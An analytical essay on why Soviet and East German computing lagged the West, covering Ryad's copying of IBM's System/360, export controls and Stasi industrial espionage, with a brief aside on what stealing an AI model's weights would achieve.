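Manufacturing skill was the clearest omission from the foreign papers, since a published circuit diagram shows how to connect transistors but not how to manufacture them so that most of them work. By 1960 students at the Moscow Power Institute had built a transistorised computer in three years, so Soviet engineers understood how to design one, but the M-220 was still four years away. Arin told Feigenbaum that the difficulty was perfecting a process for making reliable transistors.

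Even assembling a finished design depended on local skill. The Tbilisi centre received its BESM-II, a later machine in the BESM line, from Moscow in separate units that its own engineers had to put together. The university in Riga was getting a BESM-II the same way. The problem lasted well beyond 1960. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* quotes a 1970 *Scientific American* report that placed the Soviet lag in "the quality of production, not design", and a RAND study from the same year that found Soviet engineers had designed miniature circuits far more advanced than any seen in Soviet computers.

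Soviet computers were also weak in memory and peripherals (the equipment for storing data and getting it in and out). The M-20 had a main memory of 4,096 words, or units of data, and could probably handle only numbers, not letters. In Tbilisi, staff fed programs into an older Ural computer on punched 35 mm film and read the results from a narrow strip of paper like an adding machine's.

These shortages stopped programmers from using ideas they already had. Yershov had written a well-known program that translated mathematical notation into the computer's numerical code, and a British publisher had published an English edition of the book about it. Yet only a very small share of the work at Yershov's own centre used the program, mainly because the centre had no equipment for typing or printing letters. Experienced programmers were also reluctant to switch. The Tbilisi staff had designed a similar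 program, but it existed only on paper because their Ural was too small and slow to run it.

Such problems kept most Soviet programmers writing in machine code until the early 1970s, long after Western programmers had begun using languages closer to English and ordinary mathematics. Machine code is specific to one type of computer, so it is hard to reuse on another. Soviet users also had to maintain their own hardware, and their modifications often kept programs from running on other computers of the same model. American manufacturers supplied large operating systems with their machines, while Soviet users wrote nearly everything themselves. By the early 1970s, Soviet software consisted mainly of programs that could each be used at only one computing centre, and the country had little experience of building large software systems.

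American companies also learned from their customers. Many had sold cash registers, typewriters and punched-card machines to businesses before computers, so they already had sales staff, service engineers and a sense of what offices needed. Business customers wanted to store and print large amounts of information, which pushed manufacturers to improve memory, storage and printers. Soviet engineers could read about the resulting products, but they had no comparable group of customers telling them what to fix next.

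Not all of this was secret or hard to learn. Western journals and catalogues described printers that could handle letters, and simple languages for processing business data were also well understood. According to Goodman, neither Soviet academics nor the managers of computer factories seemed seriously interested in them. Some of the apparent lack of know-how was therefore due to low demand. Low demand and bad planning are rival explanations to isolation and need to be weighed separately.

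### Western technology that went unused

Goodman concludes that Soviet and East European specialists obtained less Western technology than they could have, and didn't use what they got particularly well. Many trained computer specialists spent their time duplicating work already done at home or abroad. Soviet organisations tried hard to get Western information and products, openly and covertly, but these efforts had little effect on the overall development of Soviet computing.

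The transistor is Goodman's best example. Its technical secrets spread quickly through the Western world, and the Soviet military knew what its American counterpart was doing with computers. Goodman argues that the Soviet military could have had transistorised machines better than the M-220 before 1964 if it had pressed and paid for them. This is a judgment about what was possible, not a documented decision, and Arin's remarks suggest that obtaining reliable transistors was a real obstacle. But if Goodman is even partly right, some of the six-year lag in the table has little to do with isolation.

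Not every unused opportunity to adopt foreign technology was a free choice. Travel restrictions may have reduced demand for the technology as well as its supply, since a factory manager who had never seen a Western company run its payroll on a computer had little reason to ask for a better printer. The Soviet evidence doesn't show how large this effect was.

Feigenbaum found no gap in fundamental ideas and expected the Soviet Union to be producing as many computers as the United States "fairly soon", but this forecast was wrong. According to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a census in January 1970 found 5,500 computers in operation in the Soviet Union, 24,000 in Western Europe and 62,500 in the United States. The Soviet count may be too low, since Goodman thought that at least one estimate published that year was. Even if the true number was twice as high, the United States had more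 than five times as many.

Feigenbaum also asked where the ideas for the next generation of Soviet research would come from, given how little room Moscow left for curiosity-driven research. Feigenbaum warned that Soviet research would always lag if those ideas came from the West. By the end of 1967 the Soviet government had announced a new family of computers, which it later chose to base on IBM's System/360.

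## The Eastern Bloc's copy of the IBM System/360

In 1967 a Soviet commission recommended that the country's next family of computers follow an American design, IBM's System/360. The Soviet Union developed this family, called the Unified System or Ryad, with five allied countries. The engineers had much more foreign information than their predecessors in the 1950s, and some foreign machines to study. Even so, Goodman judged that the work took them as long as it had taken IBM.

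### Why Soviet leaders gave up a home-grown family

IBM announced the System/360 in 1964 as a family of compatible computers, from small to very large, and had built more than 35,000 by 1970. The Soviet Union needed something similar. Its planners were worried about slowing growth and the rising share of clerical workers, and its military was beginning to see that a small, isolated computer industry couldn't keep up with the American one. The country's own Ural-10 family hadn't met these needs.

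Soviet institutes were also building machines that couldn't share programs or data. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who became the Unified System's chief designer in 1977, counts 26 institutes and design bureaus working on computers and related equipment without common standards in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. Even the byte, the group of bits that usually stands for one character, had six bits on the BESM-6 and seven on the Minsk-32.

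The government first asked its own designers for a family of compatible computers, and in 1966 the Ministry of the Radio Industry gave the task to Lebedev's institute in Moscow. The ministry disliked the institute's report and complained that its writers had no interest in building such a family. Lebedev's institute was developing its BESM computers, and Bashir Rameev's institute in Penza was developing the Urals. This account comes from Przhijalkovskiy, who had a stake in defending the later choice of IBM. If it is right, the domestic option failed partly because the people best able to build it were busy with other machines.

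In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended adopting IBM's architecture, meaning the instructions, data formats and other rules that programs depend on. It wanted to run existing IBM software, on which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of man-years. A Soviet institute had also found that IBM programs needed only a third to two thirds as much memory as similar programs for the BESM-6. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, nobody proposed an alternative. The debate was mainly about whether copying made sense under an embargo, when engineers couldn't count on getting IBM's documentation.

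Copying also looked safe, because IBM's design had already sold well and other Western manufacturers had adapted it successfully. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) suggests that avoiding risk mattered even more to Soviet leaders than the software.

East Germany pressed hardest for IBM's design when the allies discussed the project. It was already building its own IBM-compatible computer, probably with some access to American technology through Western Europe, and imported IBM machines had worked well in Eastern Europe. The main argument for a design from within the bloc was national pride.

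The choice was nearly reversed in 1969, when Rameev, by then a deputy chief designer, proposed copying Britain's System 4 and West Germany's Siemens 4004 instead. Both were licensed versions of the Spectra 70, made by the American company RCA, which had adopted IBM's architecture. The Soviet Union already had some of these European machines, and their manufacturers were ready to help. Opponents replied that too much work had gone into IBM's version, that its software was better, and that they could get it despite the embargo.

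Both sides wanted to copy a Western design. Rameev's side valued the help his plan offered from people who had built the machines, while the other side valued the larger supply of software for IBM's design. In December 1969 a group of senior officials and scientists, including Lebedev, kept IBM's design, and Rameev left the project. Holland (1974) notes in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3* that the official history dates the whole decision to that month.

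### How the allies divided the work

Moscow announced the Unified System as a Soviet project in December 1967 and spent much of 1968 persuading its allies to join. Goodman describes Hungary, Bulgaria and East Germany as the most willing, but the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) says all five allies were reluctant, because they had their own plans and most held licences for Western designs. Poland preferred its ODRA computers, which followed a British design. Romania sought French help and didn't join until 1973. Bulgaria had the least experience but began building 14 plants in the hope of exporting to the Soviet Union.

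The first generation had seven models. The production dates below come from Goodman and the CIA.

| Model | Designed in | Design it followed | Production began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ES-1010 | Hungary | a French computer, under licence | by 1973 |
| ES-1020 | Minsk (also built in Bulgaria) | System/360 | 1972 |
| ES-1021 | Czechoslovakia | a Czechoslovak design with some IBM features | by early 1974 |
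| ES-1030 | Yerevan | System/360 | late 1972 |
| ES-1040 | East Germany | System/360 | by early 1974 |
| ES-1050 | Moscow | System/360 | after 1975 |
| ES-1060 | Moscow | System/360 | 1977 or later |

The Hungarian and Czechoslovak models were political compromises and were largely incompatible with the rest. Still, the smaller countries brought skills that the Soviet Union lacked. Their specialists had had more contact with Western computing and were ahead in some kinds of software and peripherals. Goodman also describes East Germany and Hungary as useful channels for Western technology, so the Soviet Union could reduce its isolation by working with less isolated allies.

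M. E. Rakovskiy, the Soviet planning official who supervised the project, said that it involved 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers. By comparison, the entire American computer industry employed about 172,000 people in 1972, according to the CIA.

### What the engineers copied

The Unified System was a functional duplication of the IBM System/360, meaning that its machines carried out the same instructions with different components. This was enough for the project's purpose, because a program works on both machines as long as each instruction has the same effect. An exact copy would also have duplicated the circuit components, so that technicians could swap parts between the copy and the original. Goodman wrote that nobody had ever done this with a major computer system.

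The instruction set and data formats were the most accessible part of IBM's design, because IBM had to describe them to its customers' programmers and no patent protected them. The engineers also adopted IBM's channel interfaces, the standard connections between the processor and equipment such as disk drives and printers. They copied the equipment itself less completely, and many Western peripherals couldn't readily be plugged into Soviet or East European machines.

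The Soviet operating systems DOS ES and OS ES, which managed the computer's memory, peripherals and programs, had all the main features of IBM's DOS/360 and OS/360. An East German ES-1040 ran IBM's own DOS without changes, but Hungarian engineers failed to get an IBM program to run on an ES-1020. The Soviet versions kept IBM's commands and messages in English, so some operators had to work with a dictionary.

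Western experts consulted by the CIA thought that duplicating the operating systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them. Differences in hardware caused countless small faults. Young programmers found the work tedious, and few people knew how to assemble and test such large pieces of software, a skill that is hard to learn from reading. The Soviet teams made no significant improvements to IBM's systems, and the CIA suspected that they didn't fully understand why IBM had structured them that way.

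### What they had to build themselves

Much of IBM's work below the instruction set was of little use for the copy. A computer carries out an instruction such as "multiply" in many small steps, which most models in the family stored as a microprogram. IBM wrote its microprograms for its own circuits, so they were practically useless on Soviet circuits that ran at different speeds. The CIA saw signs that the designers of the ES-1020 had tried to use them anyway, which may explain why the first machines failed.

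The chips in the smaller Soviet models followed a different American product, the 7400 series from Texas Instruments. The first Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but production problems forced engineers to modify the design. American manufacturers kept these circuits fast partly by adding gold to precisely chosen areas of the chip. Soviet engineers added an extra transistor to each circuit, probably because their factories couldn't control the process as precisely.

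The ES-1050 shows how published information can mislead an isolated engineer. Its circuit boards had 12 layers, while American designers typically used no more than four for comparable boards. Western literature had praised the potential of boards with many layers, and the CIA thought the Soviet designers had probably believed it. American designers had since lost enthusiasm because each added layer made it harder to produce a board without defects, but the Soviet designers may not have noticed. Regular contact with Western engineers would probably have corrected the mistake sooner than journals did.

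Memory and disks were persistent weaknesses. The designers had specified magnetic memory cores 0.6 mm across, but the factories used 0.8 mm cores, which needed more power and gave off more heat. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimated that a typical machine had a quarter of the memory in the original plans. Most machines had either Bulgarian disk drives that held 7.25 megabytes or Western imports that held 30.

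Soviet manufacturing methods were also behind the West's. Workers wired the back panels and inserted components by hand. They tested parts with voltmeters and oscilloscopes, while most Western manufacturers tested theirs with computers.

East Germany did much better. The 1977 CIA report attributes this to taking IBM equipment apart and measuring it, which helped bring the ES-1040 to the prototype stage. Reaching that stage took at least 7,000 man-years. The report describes the aim as complete duplication, but the CIA's 1980 report, which draws on an examination of an ES-1040 circuit board, found the board didn't appear to be a copy of any Western one. It was well made and had more chips than were common on American boards. The later report is better evidence of what the East Germans built, and suggests they learned from IBM's machines without reproducing them.

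### Prototypes and production

The ES-1020 prototype appeared at exhibitions in Bulgaria and Poland in 1971. The Minsk factory made a small first batch, but the machines went back for redesign within two months. Six of the seven models were shown in Moscow in May 1973, though reportedly only three were in production.

The CIA estimated total output at 10 machines in 1971, 40 in 1972, 206 in 1973, 559 in 1974 and 886 in 1975. That is about 1,700 machines in five years, of which the Soviet Union built roughly 80%. In 1971 Rakovskiy had spoken of 12,000 to 15,000 over the same period, so the countries produced 11% to 14% of that number. Goodman cites a milder estimate, that output reached a third of the plan. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the government never published a target.

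The machines were also slower than planned. The ES-1030, for example, reached 60,000 to 70,000 operations a second instead of 100,000.

Improved versions of the ES-1020 and ES-1030 went into production in 1976. By then the bloc was also working on a second generation, Ryad-2, which followed the System/370 that IBM had introduced in 1970. The first Ryad-2 prototypes were ready in 1976, but production was only getting established in 1980. Goodman counted several thousand Unified System computers in operation by 1979.

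### What CoCom could stop

The bloc got much of its information legally. Several countries bought small and medium-sized System/360s, which came with software and the right to join SHARE. This was the main IBM users' group, where customers exchanged programs and advice. Specialists read IBM's manuals and the open literature, hired Western consultants, and met Western colleagues at conferences and on exchange visits. The United Nations sponsored a training centre in Czechoslovakia that taught programming and systems analysis.

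The Soviet Union also secretly bought some System/360s in the mid-to-late 1960s, and Goodman concluded that it could get entire IBM systems illegally if it tried hard enough. But the CIA judged that IBM's technical information, both public and proprietary, had helped more than the machines. It noted in its 1973 report that inspecting a computer might speed up work on a prototype but didn't reduce the effort needed to go from prototype to mass production.

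In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's less favourable account, the engineers lacked both proper documentation and working IBM machines. The accounts may be compatible, because information that reached one ministry or country didn't necessarily reach the engineers who needed it.

CoCom's members negotiated a common list of restricted goods, and the United States depended on its allies to enforce it. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) describes computers as among the most tightly controlled items. Smaller System/360s could be exported with approval, but other models remained under embargo. CoCom also restricted the technology and machinery for making chips.

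The controls on manufacturing equipment stopped some purchases but not others. By 1973 the Soviet Union had bought several dozen precision etching machines for circuit boards, mostly from the United States, and reportedly two complete circuit-board factories from France. It had also obtained a good deal of Western chip-making equipment, but had not managed to buy a complete chip factory. The American government had also refused to let a US firm export two plants for magnetic tape and disk packs, worth nearly $50 million.

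Software was much harder to stop than hardware. One copy of a program can supply a whole country, while a smuggled computer is a single machine that needs spare parts and trained staff. IBM also had thousands of customers around the world, any of whom could pass on a tape or a manual. Goodman saw no effective way to keep the software from the bloc, and thought a serious attempt would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union.

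This advantage depended on how IBM sold its software. For Ryad-2, the Soviet Union tried and failed to get a blanket licence for the System/370's operating software. IBM was also moving parts of its operating systems into proprietary microprograms inside the machine. The CIA expected the bloc to respond by spying on IBM itself.

### Was copying a mistake?

Cappiello argues that the 1967 decision pulled some of the country's best computer specialists away from original work and tied Soviet progress to Western innovation. Copying does impose a minimum lag, because the copier has to wait for each new IBM product. The CIA predicted in 1973 that Soviet industrial habits would freeze the design while IBM moved on, and in 1980 it expected the lag to grow.

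Cappiello quotes M. K. Sulim, the deputy minister who had set up the project, as saying that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one." This is weaker support for a native design than it seems, because the two paths may both have been forms of copying. In 1969 Sulim had backed Rameev's proposal to copy the British and German machines, and he left soon after losing the argument.

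Defenders of the decision to copy IBM can point to what users gained. The Soviet Union built about 1,370 Unified System computers in five years, probably more than all the Ural computers it made in at least seven years. Disk storage and printers that could handle Russian letters became generally available for the first time. Publishers had once considered 10,000 copies a large print run for a programming textbook, but they printed 50,000 to 100,000 copies of books on the new system.

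The Unified System didn't entirely replace native computing. It made up only about 17% of Soviet computer production by value in 1975, and work on military and scientific computers continued. But Goodman noted that several of these projects also seemed to follow American designs.

The comparison with the Urals is not quite fair, because the Unified System had far more money and political support. A native family with the same backing might have done better than the Urals, but it would still have lacked IBM's software, and Soviet institutes had little experience writing large software systems. Copying was also expensive. In 1967, Dorodnitsyn estimated its cost at 10 billion rubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, while IBM's original program cost about $5 billion. The official rate makes this comparison unreliable, but it provides no evidence that copying saved money.

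RCA's experience suggests that copying doesn't have to be slow. It adopted IBM's architecture and had its Spectra 70/45 on the market in late 1965, less than two years after IBM announced the System/360. RCA already had good components, experienced engineers and close contact with customers. The Soviet Union had to develop its chips, disks and factories while copying the computer, and would have needed them for a native design too.

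The same problem continued into the 1980s. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, by 1984 the largest IBM, Fujitsu and Hitachi computers used a denser type of chip that Soviet industry was still only planning to make, and in a limited range. Soviet engineers knew how IBM had extended its architecture, but a machine with those extensions would have been too large, power-hungry and unreliable to be worth building with the chips they had.

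## East German espionage as a substitute for open exchange

A government that can't get foreign knowledge openly can try to steal it. East Germany did so on a huge scale, and records of what its spies delivered have survived, so economists can estimate the effect on productivity. The theft seems to have raised East German productivity by about 15% relative to West Germany's. But most of the gap between the two countries remained, and the stolen material did not give East Germany a competitive chip industry.

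### What the spies delivered

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was East Germany's secret police and intelligence agency. *Science and the Stasi* (Macrakis, 2009) compares its science and technology branch to a secret mail-order business. Scientists ordered Western documents or equipment, agents obtained them, and Stasi-approved scientists graded the material before it went to research institutes. About 40% of the informants for the Stasi's foreign intelligence service worked in West German companies, research institutes and universities. Most of these informants were little-known employees, largely in electronics, and surprisingly few were at universities.

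Information obtained through espionage could be very cheap. In *Seduced by Secrets*, Macrakis describes Hans Rehder, a physicist at the electronics company Telefunken, who sold documents to the Stasi for 28 years. By 1961 Rehder had delivered material worth an estimated 4 to 5 million West German marks, in return for a salary of 400 marks a month plus lump sums.

The Stasi's foreign service destroyed most of its files before the archives opened, but a database of incoming material survived. It lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, with each item's date of arrival, the informant's code name and keywords for the contents. The 20 most productive informants supplied 22% of the items. The most productive, code-named Froebel, delivered 5,344 in eight years, almost two a day.

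A channel that depends on so few people is easily disrupted. In 1979 the Stasi officer Werner Stiller defected to West Germany and exposed more than a dozen agents. Deliveries fell that year to 6,740, the lowest of any year with complete records. They had already been falling for two years, so the defection probably explains only part of the decline. By 1988 deliveries had more than doubled, to 15,658.

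### How the study measured the benefit

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used this database to estimate how espionage affected East German industry between 1970 and 1989. They assigned the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries where they could. An item with keywords such as "microelectronics" and "crystal growing" counted once for electronics and once for chemicals. About 19% of items had no keyword that matched any of these industries, which left 151,627 items for the analysis. Electronics, including computers, was the main target, with about 5.3 items per million euros of output, compared with 0.2 in food and tobacco.

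The economists then compared these deliveries with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs, here labour and capital. An industry that produces more with the same workers and machines has higher TFP. In logarithms:

log TFP = log output − α × log capital − (1 − α) × log labour

Here α is the share of the industry's income that goes to capital. The productivity gap is the West German figure minus the East German one. In simplified form, the statistical model is:

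change in gap over three years = β × (stolen items ÷ output) + starting gap + difference in patenting + industry effect + year effect

The model must include the starting gap because industries that are far behind may catch up faster even without espionage. The industry and year effects serve the same purpose as the scientist and year effects in the First World War study.

One additional item per million euros of output narrowed the gap by about 5% over the next three years. The estimate ranged from 4.2% to 5.4% across 20 ways of calculating TFP. A similar analysis of output per worker suggests about four fifths of the narrowing came from faster growth in the East rather than slower growth in the West. This fits Macrakis's account that West German prosecutors thought the spying had done their country's industry little damage.

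The estimate would be too high if the Stasi had sent its spies to industries that were about to grow for other reasons. Glitz and Meyersson tested this in two ways. The first used only the deliveries expected from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi had chosen before it could know how each industry would develop over the next two decades. The second used the drop in deliveries after important informants stopped reporting. With one set of productivity figures, the estimate rose from 5.2% to 7.2% and 12.0%. These results don't suggest that the original figure was too high, but they are imprecise, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero (p ≈ 0.15 for both).

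### How much espionage was worth

Without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German industry was 30% as productive as West German industry, it would have been 26% as productive without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as a gain of about 15% (1 ÷ (1 − 0.133) ≈ 1.15) and puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year. Spread over 20 years, a 15% gain is about 0.7% of extra productivity growth a year.

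That is a good return for a spy agency, but it is small compared with the productivity gap between East and West Germany. The study's figures imply that the average East German electronics worker produced about 14% as much as the average West German one.

The size of the effect is uncertain because 16 industries is a small sample. The main analysis also uses overlapping three-year periods, so the same year counts several times. With periods that don't overlap, the full model still gives 5.3%, but simpler versions give 2.9% and 4.1%, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero. The result also depends heavily on electronics. Over five-year periods, leaving it out reduces the estimate for TFP from 3.4% to 0.8%, though neither figure is precise. Espionage probably helped, but 13.3% is a rough estimate.

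### Which secrets were useful

Most of the gains from espionage came from a small number of high-quality items. Iaria and colleagues found a similar pattern in open science during the First World War, when losing access to the best 1% of papers caused most of the harm. The number of documents stolen is therefore a poor measure of how much a country has learned.

The gains were also larger in industries that were closer to the West German level, probably because a stolen production method is most useful to a factory that already has most of the necessary equipment and skills. If so, espionage is least useful to the industries that isolation has left furthest behind.

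Electronics, the Stasi's main target, had the fourth-largest productivity gap of the 16 industries, so it should have been among the least able to benefit from espionage. That is hard to reconcile with the overall estimate's heavy dependence on electronics, and the sample is too small to resolve the question.

### Fewer patents

Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The estimates imply roughly one fewer application for every seven stolen items. In remarks to *Science* that OODA Loop reproduced, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader". Macrakis argued in the same article that easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research.

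The fall in patents isn't necessarily a loss. It makes sense for a poor country to stop reinventing things it can steal, and East German patents had little visible connection with later productivity growth. East German inventors in fields well supplied by espionage were also more likely than others to continue inventing after reunification, so they may have learned something lasting from the stolen material. Doing less research would mainly be a problem when a country needed something that it couldn't steal, or couldn't use without experience of its own.

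### The one-megabit chip

East Germany's most famous attempt to catch up in microelectronics was the U61000, a memory chip that could store one megabit, or about 35 typewritten pages. In 1977 a report had warned the ruling party's Central Committee that the country was up to nine years behind the world's best in microelectronics. According to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014), the government responded with industrial espionage and billions in research spending.

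The Politburo, the party's top leadership, approved the one-megabit chip project on 11 February 1986, according to the German newspaper Jungle World. A research centre in Dresden developed the chip with the optics manufacturer Carl Zeiss Jena, whose director, Wolfgang Biermann, had ordered documents and samples from the Stasi. On 12 September 1988 the developers presented a chip to the East German leader, Erich Honecker. The Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C* adds that staff had secretly swapped the original for a similar chip just before the ceremony.

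By then Toshiba had been mass-producing one-megabit chips for two years, and a four-megabit chip was in development. Trial production began in 1989, the year the Berlin Wall fell, and the Dresden centre made only small quantities. Marotz estimates that each chip cost about 100 times as much as its Western equivalent.

The apparent reduction in East Germany's lag from nine years to two comes from comparing an East German sample with a Japanese product already in mass production. For 16-bit microprocessors, which East Germany did mass-produce, the lag behind their introduction in the United States was about seven and a half years.

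### Why documents and samples weren't enough

As Soviet engineers had found with transistors, information about a component isn't enough to make it reliably. If a chip goes through 300 steps and each step ruins 1% of the chips, only about 5% will work at the end (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If each step ruins 0.1%, about 74% will work. Engineers make most of this improvement by running the factory and finding and correcting what goes wrong, and what they learn on one generation of chips prepares them for the next.

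East Germany also had trouble getting the machinery. The East German companies Carl Zeiss Jena and Elektromat Dresden had to develop much of the production equipment themselves, including machines for drawing and etching circuits. Some equipment was smuggled in. Macrakis describes how a West German businessman used a route through Indonesia to smuggle in an American ion implanter, a machine that changes the electrical properties of silicon. Western intelligence had fitted it with a self-destruct device, and it blew up some time after it arrived in December 1989.

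But missing information and equipment can't be the whole explanation. In 1985 Toshiba secretly agreed to sell East Germany the equipment and know-how for making 256-kilobit chips, the previous generation, for 25 million West German marks. By all accounts Toshiba was a helpful supplier, but each chip still cost more than 566 East German marks to make, and the government sold them to its own manufacturers for 17. East German factories struggled to keep their production rooms clean enough, and bottlenecks in the planned economy held up mass production. Opening the borders to information without changing the economy would not have solved these problems.

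Macrakis argues that the Stasi was good at collecting secrets, but that East Germany failed to integrate them into its economy. The agency also became absorbed in the routines of spying and lost sight of what the secrets were for. Macrakis thinks espionage worked in the 1960s, when it helped East Germany copy IBM's System/360 for the Unified System, but couldn't keep up with the computing revolution of the 1980s.

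Macrakis and the economists disagree less than they seem to. The economists estimate how much worse East German industry would have done without espionage, while Macrakis asks whether espionage allowed it to catch up. Stolen information could make many ordinary factories more productive and still not be enough to produce a competitive memory chip.

### What theft can do for a follower

Espionage can spare a lagging country the cost of research and help it avoid dead ends. It works best where local industry is already fairly strong, and a few well-chosen secrets can be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* warns that East Germany's planned economy, the trade embargo and later changes in spying technology all limit how far the results apply today. The 13.3% figure in particular shouldn't be used in a forecast for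 another country without adjustment.

A country that relies on theft is unlikely to lead because, like the copiers of IBM's computers, it has to wait for someone else's product. It lags by at least the time it takes to obtain a secret and then put it to use. East Germany needed about two and a half years just to get from the Politburo's decision to a working sample of a memory chip, and by then the leaders in the field were developing the next generation. *The Seductions of Snooping* (Gudrais, 2008) quotes Macrakis as writing that science based on "pirated and cloned technology can never be a leader".

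A country that steals technology can later lead, so "never" is too strong if it rules that out. Macrakis notes that parts of Japan's electronics industry were far better than East Germany's at turning secrets into products, and had a much stronger economy behind them. Theft can help a capable follower reach the point where its own research takes over, but East Germany's weaker industry never reached that point.

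A stolen AI model would be closer to IBM's software than to a memory chip, because its parameters are a file and a country with enough compute could run a copy without learning how to train the original. So espionage could reduce an isolated country's lag much faster than it did in East German microelectronics, at least in using AI. But the copy would start to fall behind as soon as the original developer improved its model, and building a better model would still require chips, engineers and experience in training models.

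## How much of the Soviet lag isolation explains

By the mid-1980s most American specialists placed the Soviet Union five to ten years behind the United States in computing. Information isolation seems to explain less than half of that lag. For mainframes, the large general-purpose computers of the Unified System, a reasonable estimate is that isolation caused one to three years of a seven- or eight-year lag. Most of the rest came from the Soviet economy's poor use of the knowledge it had.

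### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) has the most detailed estimates. The agency mostly compared the dates on which American and Soviet-bloc manufacturers first delivered civilian products that did the same job:

| Technology | Lag in years |
| --- | --- |
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
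| Mainframes | 7 to 8 |
| Large software systems | 5 to 10 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |
| Magnetic tape drives | about 18 |

A first delivery date doesn't measure how many units followed or how well they worked. When the CIA accounted for quantity, quality and cost, it added about four years to the mainframe lag, for a total of 11 or 12 years for ordinary users. This may be why published estimates for the same year differ so much. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989) cites 1985 estimates of 10 to 15 years, while the CIA put the hardware lag at 4 to 10 years in November 1985.

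It is hard to tell whether the lag was still growing by then. In the late 1970s, Time magazine reported a lag of three to ten years that was not shrinking. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), which records a November 1986 conference of American experts, gives five to ten years or more and adds that the lag had grown in some areas. In 1988, a committee of the US National Research Council also estimated it at about five to ten years. The last two estimates are not independent, because Goodman took part in the conference and led the committee, as *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology* reports.

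The growth of the lag is clearer over a longer period. The Soviet Union was about two years behind with its first stored-program computer and four to six years behind with the machines of the mid-1960s. Both generations of the Unified System arrived seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. The CIA expected the American lead to grow by another one to three years by 1986, but the later estimates are too coarse to confirm that it did.

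### Isolation and the embargo

The best direct estimate of how long missing information delayed the Soviets comes from microprocessors. The CIA thought that a Soviet team with an American microprocessor would need one to four years to work out how to reproduce it. A company with a licence, the original designs and help from the designers would save much of that time.

The software lag, which the CIA estimated at five to ten years, is harder to blame on isolation. Western programs were easy to get and copy, so software should have had one of the shortest lags if access to foreign products had been the main constraint. Software probably lagged because much useful software has to fit a particular factory or office, so somebody has to write or adapt it locally. Soviet programmers also had low pay, poor tools and little contact with their users.

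The embargo probably did the most damage by restricting Soviet access to the most powerful computers. *Cold War Computer Arms Race* presents it as part of a successful American-led strategy to disadvantage the Soviet Union, which bought and stole computer technology rather than creating its own. For example, the embargo blocked the sale of a Cyber 76, a $13 million computer that the Soviet Union spent three years trying to buy, officially for weather forecasting. According to Time, it could perform up to 12 million operations a second, while the fastest planned model of the Unified System would manage 1.5 million. The refusal denied the Soviet Union both computing power and a design to study. Bohdan Szuprowicz, an adviser to American companies, found it "very difficult to believe" that Soviet engineers would not have got helpful ideas from the machine.

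But the embargo applied to the whole bloc, and some members did better than others. Bulgaria, which had the least computing experience of the original partners, began making 200-megabyte disk drives about four years before the Soviet Union announced its own. The Soviet drive came about ten years after IBM's. Bulgaria's head start suggests that something other than the embargo caused about four of those ten years of delay, such as how the allies divided the work.

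### Planning and weak demand

Soviet factories had to meet production targets, and installing a computer interrupted production while the staff learned to use it. *Soviet Computers and Cybernetics* (Gilbert, 1980) surveyed complaints in the Soviet press and found that the plan made no allowance for this delay. A manager who installed a computer therefore risked missing the target for little reward. The factories that made computers had targets too, which gave them reason to ship machines on time whether or not they worked well.

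Soviet critics in the 1960s mostly complained of too little central direction, so "central planning" is a slightly misleading name for the problem. Factory design bureaus answered to two industrial ministries, while independent research institutes answered to the academies of sciences, and factories rarely built the institutes' machines. The CIA also blamed extreme secrecy between Soviet organisations, which is distinct from information isolation but has a similar effect on engineers.

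Demand from ordinary users was weak. Time magazine estimated that the United States had 300,000 computers and the Soviet Union had 22,000, and that three quarters of the American ones did commercial work such as billing and payroll. The Soviet State Bank, the largest bank in the world, had no modern computerised system for processing cheques. The airline Aeroflot bought two American computers to handle reservations for international flights but left domestic ones uncomputerised.

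This low demand was partly the state's choice, since it could have supplied more than it did. The experts at the 1986 conference pointed out that Soviet industry could have mass-produced pocket calculators for the country's engineers, but made only a few elementary models. Organisations that got computers often used less than half of the machines' capacity. According to Gilbert, some managers wanted a computer mainly as a status symbol.

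Weak demand also made it harder to learn how to manufacture chips. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. American manufacturers credited large production runs for much of their high share of working chips, and a factory with few customers gets less of this practice. Some of what its engineers lack is therefore experience they could have gained at home, even though it looks like a lack of foreign know-how.

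### The national network that ministries resisted

Soviet scientists tried several times between 1959 and 1989 to build a nationwide computer network, and failed every time. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, proposed linking computers at large factories and government agencies into one system for managing the economy. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) says that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev never supported the plan. Kitov lost his army post and party membership, according to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*.

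Victor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea of a national computer network in the 1960s. Soviet leaders considered his most ambitious version, called OGAS, after they learned of ARPANET, the American research network that went online in 1969. So news from abroad helped the project. The main opposition came from Soviet ministries, which stood to lose influence if a network gave others direct access to economic data.

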